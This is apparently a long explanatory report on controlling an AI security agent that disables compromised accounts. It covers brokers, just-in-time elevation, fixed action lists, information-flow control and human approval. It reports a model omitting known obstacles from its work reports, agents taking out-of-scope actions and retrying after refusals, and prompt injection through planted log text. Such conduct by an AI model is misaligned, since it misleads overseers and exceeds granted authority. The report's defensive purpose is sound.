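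OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Such an omission could be serious for an identity agent. If the agent revokes the clerk's sessions, fails to disable his account and reports that it has contained the attack, the analyst may go back to sleep while the attacker signs in again. The agent's program can avoid this by taking the result of each call from the directory's response instead of the model's summary.

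### Locking out every administrator

An agent can also cause serious harm when its diagnosis is correct. Suppose someone signs in to an administrator's account at 03:00 from the address behind the password spraying. The audit log shows that this account has just registered new second factors for four other administrators. The account-response agent concludes that an intruder controls one administrator's account and may control all five. It requests temporary administrator rights, and the on-call analyst approves the request because the agent's summary is accurate.

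The agent then considers each of the 15 administrators' accounts separately. If it leaves a compromised account enabled, the company could lose control of the directory. If it disables a clean one, an administrator loses a few hours' work. The agent therefore decides to disable even the ten accounts that show no sign of tampering, and by 03:06 it has disabled all 15.

Disabling a clean account does little harm only while another administrator can re-enable it. An agent that assumes the harm is always small will underestimate the damage of locking out the last administrator. Suppose analysts can re-enable ordinary staff, but only an administrator can re-enable another administrator. The agent has no tool for re-enabling accounts, and its temporary rights soon expire. If it disables every administrator, the people who need to remove the intruder can't sign in.

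The intruder may be less affected. Access tokens he obtained earlier can work until they expire. If he has added a credential to a service principal, he can still use it, because disabling people's accounts does not affect service principals.

Several of the controls in the company's threat model would not have prevented this. A person approved the administrator rights, and the cap of 20 disabled accounts per hour allows all 15. The temporary rights also override the exclusion that normally protects administrators from the agent. What is missing is a check on who would be left. If A is the set of accounts that can restore administrators and D is the set of disabled accounts, ordinary code can refuse any request that would break the condition

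|A \ D| ≥ k

The left side is the number of accounts in A that are still enabled. With k = 2, the agent could disable 13 of the 15 accounts and would have to leave the last two to a person.

This rule is risky because the intruder may control one of the accounts left enabled. If he controls five of the 15 and the agent leaves two enabled at random, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them is his. The agent should therefore disable the five accounts it has evidence against and let a person decide about the rest. The remaining administrators must also be reachable, since an enabled account is of little use if its owner is on a flight. Emergency accounts kept out of daily use would help, provided the agent cannot disable them.

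### Are these only permission mistakes?

Excessive access explains a good deal of what went wrong in these cases. An agent cannot disable an account if the directory rejects the call, whatever the model outputs. AISI could have withheld internet access from its agents, and correct network settings would have kept Claude off the open internet. Shah recommends restricting an agent's tools to the minimum, since a debugging agent with read-only access cannot change anything.

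Privileged access makes harm possible, but in tests by Shah and AISI, the choice of model affected how likely it was. In a statement on its own incident, quoted by Dunton, AISI warns of harm when capable agents in a "privileged-access setting" take unintended action beyond their authorised scope. Shah gave all eight models the same tools and the same harmless logs, and the number of runs with a dangerous command ranged from none to 22 out of 50. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

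Ordinary permissions also can't express some of the necessary limits. A directory usually allows a company to grant or withhold the right to disable administrators' accounts, but not to cap the number at 13 out of 15. The company can put that limit in the agent's program. Counting such limits as permissions would make nearly every accident a permission mistake, but the company would still have to foresee the accident to write the rule.

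Narrower permissions prevent some failures better than others. They work well against excessive scope when the company can state the boundary in advance, and against a wrong target when the alert names a single account. They do much less about a wrong diagnosis, because disabling a clerk's account requires the same permission whether an intruder is using it or the clerk is using it from a trade fair.

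## Limiting what the agent can reach and for how long

Narrower permissions may not prevent a wrong diagnosis, but they limit how many accounts it can harm. A company can narrow an agent's access by operation, account, rate and time.

### Amount and duration

Standing privilege is powerful access that stays active even when it is not in use. Just-in-time access replaces it with access granted for a single task, such as the agent's temporary administrator rights. Privileged access management is the practice of storing powerful credentials, granting temporary access and recording who used it. The term also refers to the products that do this.

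Least privilege limits an agent's access to what its job requires, while just-in-time access limits how long the agent has it, so an agent can have one without the other. If the account-response agent permanently holds only the right to revoke sessions, it has least privilege but not just-in-time access. If it becomes a full administrator for ten minutes to disable one clerk's account, its access is temporary but far too broad. Buying a product does not guarantee either one. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that some companies had licences for Microsoft's just-in-time service, Privileged Identity Management (PIM), but left their most powerful roles permanently assigned.

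Most identities hold more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. In Delinea's *What is zero standing privilege?*, only 8% of survey respondents said they use short-lived credentials. Delinea sells privileged access products, so this figure is better read as a claim about its market than as a measurement.

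### Keeping the credential away from the model

A credential broker is a program that holds the secret and makes the privileged call for the agent. To disable the clerk's account, it would work like this:

1. The model outputs a request that names the operation, the account and the alert. The request contains no password, key or token.
2. The agent's program sends the request to the broker, which runs on a separate machine. The program identifies itself with a credential that the directory doesn't accept.
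3. The broker checks that its rules allow the request.
4. The broker adds an access token and calls the directory.
5. The broker returns the result without the token, and the program passes it to the model.

The agent needs the credential in step 2 so that it can request another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separating this starting identity from the authority to act, so that the first credential doesn't give the agent access to everything.

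A broker prevents an intruder on the agent's machine from copying the agent's credential and calling the directory from anywhere. The intruder can only send requests to the broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar proxy for healthcare agents, which also restricts the rate, size and destination of requests. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, call what the agent receives a "non-exportable action capability". It resembles the capabilities Hardy wanted for the compiler, since the agent can use it for one purpose but can't hand it to anyone else.

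*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a broker sold by the researchers' own company, Corvic. Code in the agent's environment made an authenticated call to GitHub without holding the credential. The researchers then looked for the credential in the environment's settings and files, and checked whether the broker would send it to unrelated services. All 16 probes gave the expected result, but this was a small functional check by the vendor.

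Their estimates of the remaining risk are more informative, although they rest on judgement. On a scale up to 25, the estimated risk from secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, and the risk from indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The risk from excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker that holds a powerful token will use it for any request its rules allow.

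A broker also protects only the calls that go through it. If an engineer leaves an old key in a configuration file, another tool on the agent's machine can still use that key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends keeping every long-lived secret on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway has no long-lived secret to use.

### A reader and an actor

The account-response agent reads text written by strangers and changes accounts under the same identity. The distribution company could split it into a reader and an actor. The reader would search the logs and directory records under a read-only identity and send the actor three fields: an operation from a short list, an account identifier and an alert number. The actor could change accounts but would never read the logs or tickets. The actor doesn't need a language model, so the broker can fill that role.

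Pirch and colleagues found that file access in the four agents they tested lacked this privilege separation. Kenney and colleagues also advise separate identities for reading and writing.

| Path to harm | One identity | Reader and actor |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the credential used to read logs | He can disable and reset accounts | He can read data but change nothing |
| An outsider exploits a flaw in the code that processes logs | He gains the agent's power over accounts | He can read data and send requests to the actor |
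| Planted text convinces the model that an honest clerk is an intruder | The agent disables the account | The reader requests it and the actor disables the account |
| Planted text convinces the model to close a true alert | The intruder remains | The intruder remains |
| A thief copies the credential used to change accounts | He can disable and reset accounts | The same, but fewer programs handle the credential |

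The split closes the first path for account changes and narrows the second. It does little about false diagnoses, because the actor has no evidence of its own to check them against. The three fields also have to stay free of prose. If the developers add a "reason" field and give the actor a language model, text planted in the log can reach the actor through that field.

Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that in Microsoft Entra, agents' credentials belong to a blueprint, a template from which administrators create agent identities. If the reader and actor share a blueprint, anyone who steals its credential can sign in as either, so the company could lose the benefit of separating them. The reader may also inherit permissions through the blueprint that don't appear on its own directory entry. The company should therefore use two blueprints and check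 the permissions on both.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a stricter test, based on the existing Agents Rule of Two guideline. A session must not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or communicate outside. The current account-response agent combines all three. Under the proposed test, a session keeps each of these properties even after the agent gives up the related permission, and any sub-agent inherits them. An actor launched by the reader would therefore fail.

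An independent actor would meet the rule, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't follow data sent to an unrelated identity. The split therefore meets the rule partly because of this gap in enforcement. The split's value depends on how little an attacker can do by influencing three fields.

### One elevation from request to expiry

An elevation is a temporary increase in an identity's permissions. Suppose an intruder has taken over an administrator's account and the agent needs to disable it. Disabling administrators requires a powerful Entra role that is not on Microsoft's list of roles for agent identities. The company therefore lets the broker, which runs under an ordinary service principal, receive the elevation. The agent's identity does not hold the role, but the role is still within the agent's reachable authority because the agent can ask the broker to use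 it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The agent requests the right to disable one named account for ten minutes and gives a reason |
| 03:02 | The on-call analyst approves, and the directory adds the right |
| 03:03 | The broker obtains an access token that lasts one hour |
| 03:04 | The broker disables the account |
| 03:12 | The directory removes the right |
| 04:03 | The token expires |

The times are invented, but the steps resemble those in PIM, where people request a role by giving a reason, a duration and, if they wish, a narrower scope. According to Microsoft, PIM adds and removes the role within seconds. Users can't give up a role during the first five minutes, so a one-minute task still keeps the role active for at least five minutes.

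At 03:12 the directory shows that the elevation has ended, but the token may work for another 51 minutes. This is because the service that receives the token normally checks its signature and reads the permissions and expiry time inside it, without contacting Entra again (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). According to Microsoft, the default token lifetime is one hour.

Microsoft addresses this gap with continuous access evaluation. Entra notifies participating services of critical events, such as an administrator revoking a user's sessions, and the services then reject the affected tokens. Microsoft therefore lets tokens last up to 28 hours in sessions that use continuous access evaluation. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) says this is reasonable only if every application and client takes part, and not all of them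 do.

The service is less useful to a broker. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three events that revoke a service principal's tokens early: the principal is disabled, deleted, or found to be at high risk. The list does not include the end of an elevation, so the broker should keep the token only in memory and discard it at 03:04. If someone steals the token anyway, the company can disable the service principal, but that also stops the agent from containing attacks.

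The reverse problem arises when the analyst withdraws her approval while a request is pending. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with coding agents that had permission to publish software. A service that checked only whether the software had changed went ahead with all 12 publications whose approval had been withdrawn, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication blocked them all. The broker likewise needs to check that the approval still stands just before it calls the directory.

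### Fifty times less exposure

Always-on access is live for 168 hours a week. Twenty elevations of ten minutes each are live for 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours, which is about 50 times less. In general, if elevations don't overlap, weekly exposure is the number of elevations multiplied by how long each remains usable. The calculation has to count the token as well as the right:

| Time each of 20 elevations remains usable | Live per week | Compared with always-on access |
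|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 50 times less |
| 1 hour, with a default token issued at the start | 20 hours | 8 times less |
| 4 hours | 80 hours | 2 times less |
| 28 hours | Up to 168 hours | No reduction if spread evenly |

The four-hour row is realistic for companies that give agents the same settings as people. Compass Security found that many companies set the maximum duration for powerful roles above four hours, and it recommends two to four. A program that disables one account doesn't need the hours that an administrator may need for a task.

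Limiting how long elevated access lasts protects mainly against an attacker who steals a credential and has to use it at once. Compass Security observes that PIM adds protection only at the moment of activation, so an attacker who already holds an administrator's long-lived sign-in token can wait for the administrator to activate a role and then use that role. The account-response agent also tends to request elevation during attacks, when an intruder is most likely to be watching.

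Granting elevated rights only for short periods doesn't protect against a manipulated agent that can trigger the elevation itself. An outsider who plants a convincing story in a log can get the agent to request the right. If the company grants such requests automatically, the outsider doesn't need to steal anything or wait for the right to become active. Microsoft says that agents can file their own requests for its access packages, which give them time-limited permissions. An administrator can require up to three stages of approval, in which case the protection depends on the approvers.

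A program can also do a lot in ten minutes. At ten calls a second, an agent could disable all 4,985 ordinary staff accounts in just over eight minutes.

Vendors present just-in-time access as a central defence for agents, and SC Media's coverage of a SailPoint event reports calls for it. Neither that report nor Delinea's survey compares incidents at companies with and without it. Compass Security's assessments are more independent, but they show how configurations fail and don't measure how much harm good ones prevent. The case for short-lived access therefore rests on how credentials work, with little evidence from incidents.

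### Limits by action, account and rate

Programs change accounts in Entra through the Microsoft Graph interface. Office 365 for IT Pros (2025) describes separate Graph permissions for disabling accounts and revoking sessions, and *User-PasswordProfile.ReadWrite.All* documents another for resetting passwords. The company therefore doesn't need to give the agent permission to edit everything about every user, which Microsoft blocks for agent identities anyway.

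Limiting the agent to narrow actions doesn't limit which accounts it can act on. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that application permissions, which programs use when no one is signed in, apply to every user account in the directory. Administrators can restrict some roles to part of the directory, but Microsoft doesn't let agent identities hold User Administrator or any custom role. The company can instead give a restricted role to the broker's service principal and add a rule in the broker that rejects accounts outside the permitted group. As with excluding administrators' accounts, only the directory restriction also stops someone who steals the broker's credential from reaching other accounts.

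Microsoft's blocks on agent permissions are useful but incomplete. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities in its tests and succeeded with 944, six of which it classed as dangerous. For example, Entra refused a permission to manage all applications but accepted a similar one that lets an agent add credentials to them. A company that relied on the blocks could unknowingly give an agent a path to full control.

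Rate limits restrict how fast an agent can act, which neither kind of scope does. Under the threat model's cap of 20 disabled accounts an hour, a misled agent with always-on access could still disable 3,360 accounts in a week if nobody intervened. If the company also makes the right to disable accounts available only through just-in-time elevation, 20 ten-minute elevations in separate hours would allow at most 400. The broker has to keep the count, and a new session must not reset it.

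*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends rate limits because they also help reveal attempts to gain more privilege. An agent that suddenly reaches its limit on a quiet night deserves an analyst's attention even if every request was permitted.

### When nobody can list the steps in advance

Least privilege requires knowing what access a task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform many functions, and that the user who gives it a task may have no security expertise. Granting too much access leaves permissions the task doesn't need available to an attacker, while granting too little makes the agent fail or ask for more so often that people approve without looking.

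The company cannot predict which logs the account-response agent will need for an investigation, but it knows in advance which changes the agent may make. The reader can therefore have fairly broad access to logs and directory records, while the actor is limited to a short list of operations. The reader's broad access creates a privacy risk, since a thief with its credential could see a great deal about employees.

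Agents with more varied work need permissions that change with the task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needed. The data were 600 tasks from an invented company, with 100 set aside for testing. Compared with granting every permission, limits based on the department's role removed 27.9% of access, with riskier permissions given more weight. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

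However, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set for real use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system should have left in place. A general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld needed permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted excessive permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the smaller model at the same setting. For an agent meant to contain intruders, a missing permission can be as harmful as an excessive one.

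The method also relies on the task description, and Noyan warns that a poisoned description leads to excessive permissions. Since outsiders can write part of the account-response agent's alerts, its permissions should depend on the alert's type, which the log system sets, and never on free text in the record.

Parkinson and colleagues would put a price on extra access. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily obtain more, within limits set by its owner, by spending from a budget that refills over time. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

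s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of that combination the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, a session with one of the three properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The system refuses the third outright. The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold over any period, even if an attacker controls the model. Nobody has yet tested the full design.

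One part of the proposal, showing the model the prices so that it can choose a cheaper way to do the task, has some support. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found in simulations that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a tool fails. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on 544 such scenarios. Showing each tool's privilege reduced excessive choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help.

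Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case. Even then, the model either failed or used a risky tool in almost half the scenarios. The tests also cover only unnecessary use of privilege, whereas a model that has accepted an attacker's false diagnosis may treat even the riskiest permission as justified.

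## Restricting and approving each action

Besides narrowing the agent's permissions, the company can decide which requests the agent's program accepts and which of them need a person's agreement.

### The fixed action list

A fixed action list restricts the model to a predefined set of operations. The model selects an operation and supplies its arguments, such as the account to disable. Ordinary code checks the request and carries it out, so the model never writes its own commands. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted planner and to refuse any request that does not parse.

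Koutidis and colleagues built such a list for their alert-reading system. It has six entries: block an internet address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, and run a custom script from a template. If the model selects the entry for blocking an address, the system's central program looks up the command for the computer's operating system and inserts the address. An attacker who has misled the model can influence the choice of entry and the address, but no other part of the command.

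Before it sends a command, the program checks that the operation is on the list, that each argument fits a strict pattern, and that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no characters that would allow a second command to be added. The program also caps the number of actions per cycle and waits before it repeats an action on the same target.

Shah proposes a stricter rule for debugging agents, in which reads run automatically, changes need approval, and a check in code blocks every identity and shell command. The account-response agent could not work under that rule because every change it makes is an identity command. A fixed action list lets the company permit a few identity operations and block the rest.

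### One order through every check

Suppose the model has read the clerk's sign-in history and sends the broker three fields: "disable account", his account identifier and the alert number. The broker could check the request as follows.

| Check | What the broker refuses |
|---|---|
| The output has exactly the three expected fields | Free text, extra fields, half-finished answers |
| The operation is on the list | "Create account", "assign role" |
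| The identifier matches exactly one account in the directory | Invented or ambiguous names |
| The account appears in the alert | Accounts that planted text brought in from elsewhere |
| The account does not lead to full control of the directory | Administrators, the help-desk supervisor |
| The agent has disabled fewer than 20 accounts this hour | Mass lockouts |
| Any approval the rules require is still in force | Unapproved or withdrawn requests |

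The clerk's order passes, so the broker builds the call from its own template and sends it to the directory.

Now suppose the model confuses the clerk with a colleague in payroll and orders the colleague's account disabled. The attacker tried a password on her account too, without success, so her name is among the several hundred in the alert. The order passes every check in the table: she is a real employee, she appears in the alert, she is not an administrator, and the hourly count is low. No check tests whether an intruder is using her account.

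The threat model's second piece of evidence could catch this mistake. Before disabling an account, the broker can check whether the directory shows a successful sign-in to that account from the spraying address in the past hour. The directory shows one for the clerk but none for his colleague, so the broker blocks the order to disable her account. An outsider can't create such a record for her without her password.

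This works because password spraying leaves clear evidence that can be looked up. It would not help the clerk at the trade fair, who really did sign in from an unfamiliar address. Engineers also have to write a separate condition for each type of alert, and each addition makes the agent more like the scripted playbook it was meant to improve on.

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let agents trigger live enforcement from a fixed list of actions without human approval. One of their agents looked for traffic between an infected machine and its attacker, and another looked for data theft. Both could request only a network block. In 13 of 18 trials of a simulated ransomware-style attack, a block contained the attack at the first machine. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt.

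In the other five trials the attack ran to completion, with seven machines infected and four files stolen. One agent examined the evidence and declined to act. The other four failed the format check, including one that had earlier produced eight reports in the required form but left the report out of its final answer. Strict parsing therefore reduces containment somewhat, though the effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials and GPT-4o-mini in two of six.

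Every block targeted the attacker's address and port. The trials all used one attack scenario and included no attack-free periods, so they can't show how often such an agent would block something harmless. Barbieri and colleagues checked only afterwards that each target had appeared in the telemetry. They want future versions to enforce this check before acting, but note that identity targets first need an agreed naming format. One employee may appear in different logs as an email address, a staff number and a display name.

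### What the constrained-action study measured

Koutidis and colleagues separately tested the fixed action list and a filter on incoming text. For the filter, they placed NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, between the agent and its model. One model call checks the text for an injection. If there is none, the main model answers, and another call checks the answer for personal or infrastructure data.

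The attack set combined 150 prompts from three published collections, wrapped in log formats, with 50 disguised versions that used, for example, look-alike letters or encoded text. A small local model without the guardrail recognised 50 of these 200 texts (25.0%). With the guardrail, the system caught 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because text that passes the filter needs three model calls in a row. One call in twenty took more than 27 seconds. An investigation with six model calls would spend about 85 seconds on them. That is acceptable against the average breakout time of 29 minutes that CrowdStrike reports, but not against its fastest case of 27 seconds. A smaller model in front of the guardrail cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58.0%.

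The 94.5% figure is weak evidence about the planted texts most likely to mislead a security agent. The three collections test whether a model complies with openly harmful requests, which stand out in a log. A false diagnosis contains no harmful request, and commercial filters missed nearly all the plausible texts that Shah and Pasquini and colleagues tried.

Koutidis and colleagues then ran the complete system on 54 live alerts from three simulated attacks, and it proposed 41 actions.

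| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a remote login | 26 | 36 address blocks | None |
| Remote-control connection opened from inside | 14 | 1 order to kill a process | Wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Wrong operation: no order to disable the user |

They conclude that the fixed list and the argument checks limited the effects of both kinds of error. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they had set the system to require approval for every action, and it dispatched none of the 41. In the process case, the model took its target from the wrong field of the alert, but the argument check would have rejected that target for its format even without the approval setting.

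The four address blocks, by contrast, were on the list and correctly formed, so they would have run with the approval setting off. An intruder with a working password could then have signed in again from another address. The list kept the model from doing something worse, but nothing in the system corrected the action the model chose.

An order to disable the wrong person's account would be the same kind of error with a worse result. It would pass all three checks, because a pattern for user names matches every employee's name. The study does not estimate how often this would happen, because the agent never proposed disabling anyone and the researchers did not use identity telemetry. For the account-response agent, the results support the fixed list as protection against invented commands, but the agent's choice of accounts remains untested.

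### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice

A fixed list limits what the model can choose. CaMeL, a design from 2025, also limits what can influence the choice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address.
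3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the rules allow a value of that origin to go there.

Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan. The rules can also stop an account number in a stranger's document from reaching the payment tool. Tracking data by origin is called information-flow control.

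*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests showed a larger loss in task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. *SPA* (2026) tested a related design that also plans first, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied two sets of rules to a GPT-4o agent.

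| Test | Tasks completed without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *The LLMbda Calculus* | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *SPA* | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Information-flow rules, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument, same agent | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The tasks and models differ between studies, so the figures can only be compared within a row. Strict information-flow rules prevented the agents from completing between 44% and 60% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The milder rules in the last row prevented only about a quarter, because they assess each action by its own arguments instead of forbidding every consequential step once the agent has read something untrusted. The CaMeL figures come from only 48 runs of 16 tasks, and the researchers who reran CaMeL were presenting a rival to it.

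With the strict rules on, no attack succeeded in 231 completed runs of CaMeL with GPT-5.2 or in 949 completed runs of *SPA*. But only one attack in 240 succeeded with CaMeL's rules off, so most of the protection came from writing the plan before reading anything hostile. A company could adopt that part alone at a much lower cost.

The rival system, Randori, lets the planner declare in advance which untrusted data the plan may rely on. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks, and two of 432 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that another design, TACIT, completed tasks at rates close to CaMeL's. It counts one attack as successful, in which the agent only quoted a hotel review that recommended the attacker's hotel.

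The payment case is the most relevant to the account-response agent. Nobody sends the agent a request at 02:10, but the log system sets the type of each alert, and engineers could write a fixed plan for each type. Text in a user-name field then couldn't add an account to the plan or turn a session revocation into a credential reset. Whether to disable the clerk's account would still depend on what the logs contain, just as the payment depended on the file. Strict rules would refuse every order that depends on the logs' contents or send it to a person. Rules based on where the data came from are more practical. The broker could accept a decision based on times, addresses and sign-in results that the directory recorded itself, and refuse one based on anything a visitor typed.

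Neelou and colleagues, who promote a competing framework, object that CaMeL adds delay and model costs and forces developers to restructure their applications. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds CaMeL well suited to companies that can't retrain the models they buy, but criticises its reliance on a subset of Python, which makes plans hard to verify before they run.

The benefit looks larger if the company counts interruptions as well as completed tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that many agents ask a person before every consequential action. With information-flow control, the program has to ask only when untrusted data may have influenced the action. On AgentDojo, this reduced approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, with the same share of tasks completed. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning,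 nearly halved approvals again in one comparison, from 36.8 to 19.2. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving each of ten actions that follow from it.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person approving actions would stop every harmful one. They also caution that these rules don't address the model's own misreadings. A company worried about wrong diagnoses as well as planted text still needs a person or another system to check the agent's conclusion.

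### What the approver sees

An approval is only as good as the information the approver sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because users had tired of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect, which can be unclear even when the command is short.

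For the account-response agent, the broker should write the request from directory records, in this order:

- the operation, with the person's name, job and department
- the evidence, such as a successful sign-in at 02:04 from the address behind the spraying
- the effect, including who can restore access and how soon
- the number of accounts the agent has disabled in the past hour
- the agent's own explanation, labelled as such.

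The explanation comes last because the model writes it and may have been misled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a set of tested design rules for the programs that run agents, likewise puts the program's warning before the agent's words. Under its rules, requests may not be answered automatically, and stopping the agent withdraws all its open requests. A safer design for phones lets users refuse a request from a notification on a locked screen, but not grant it.

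Four of the five programs tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* would wait indefinitely for an answer to an approval request. This is dangerous at night, when an analyst may not respond. The company should treat silence as a refusal and call a second analyst after a few minutes.

A refusal also has to cover the agent's later attempts to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying another approach after several refusals. The broker can block such attempts by rejecting further requests about the same account until an analyst reopens the case.

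An approval must be tied to the exact action that then runs. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue this in *Approve What, Exactly?*, drawing on European payment rules that tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The broker can enforce this by storing the request, building the analyst's screen from the stored copy and executing only that copy, once. If the model later names a different account, the analyst gets a new approval request.

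### How often approvers notice

The largest test of approvals comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier, a separate automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

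Both checks together would have done little better than the classifier alone. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, so 110 got past both.

The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so careful analysts may do better. But Anthropic also found that real users approve 97% of individual prompts, compared with 61% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to examine one substantial proposal more closely than a stream of small ones, although users will have refused some plans over taste rather than safety.

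The classifier's score would not apply to identity work, because the test commands were recognizably dangerous from their text alone. An order to disable the clerk's account reads the same whether or not an intruder is using the account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Studies by researchers with no product to sell support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though better code could explain part of this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they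 missed defects as on tasks where they found them.

A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is a reason to show the analyst the decisive evidence directly, since she may not look for it.

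None of these experiments involved security analysts deciding on account lockouts. The closest evidence is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), in which 25 practitioners from security operations centres named over-reliance on language models as a central concern. They expected that delegating more to a model would shift the danger from false alarms, their usual worry, to missed attacks.

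### Two people for the gravest steps

Shah compares human confirmation to the dual authorisation that cloud systems already use, in which two people must agree to a sensitive change. The distribution company could require this before the agent gets temporary administrator rights and before anyone switches off an approval rule. This would mainly protect against a stolen session, because an intruder who controls one analyst's account could otherwise approve the agent's request alone. For the same reason, nobody should approve an action on their own account.

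A second approver improves judgement only if both are paying attention. If each notices a share c of the wrong requests, and they judge independently, together they notice

1 − (1 − c)²

Two approvers working independently would together catch 96% if they were careful analysts who each noticed 80%, but 25% if each noticed 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. Real approvers are not fully independent, since each may relax knowing that a colleague will also look. Each should review the evidence separately, before seeing the other's answer.

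### The approval load

With 1,000 sign-in alerts a month and a 2% error rate on the harmless ones, the agent would try to disable about 39 accounts. This example assumes ten searches per alert, three changes per case (revoke, disable, reset), and three minutes of an analyst's time per request.

| What needs approval | Requests a month | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | About 10,100 | About 500 hours |
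| Every change | 117 | 6 hours |
| Each case once, covering all three changes | 39 | 2 hours |
| Credential resets only | 39, none of them at night | 2 hours |

If the six analysts had to approve every tool call, they would spend about half their working time on it and learn to click without reading. They easily have time to approve each case once. This should also keep them alert, because about half of the requests are wrong, whereas most of a coding agent's approval prompts are for harmless actions.

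The monthly total doesn't show how heavy the workload can be at night or during an attack. If a third of the cases arise at night, the on-call analyst is woken 13 times a month. In a real attack on 200 accounts, at three minutes per approval, she could approve 20 an hour, which matches the hourly cap, and would need ten hours to finish. She could approve all 200 as one list, but a single wrong name would be easy to miss.

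Approval is harder in larger operations. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that security analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. With 20,000 alerts a day and the same 2% error rate, an agent would send about 400 mistaken requests daily. Reviewing them would take 20 hours, and nearly all of them should be refused. The agent's error rate has to fall before approval can work at that scale.

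### Acting at the speed of an attack

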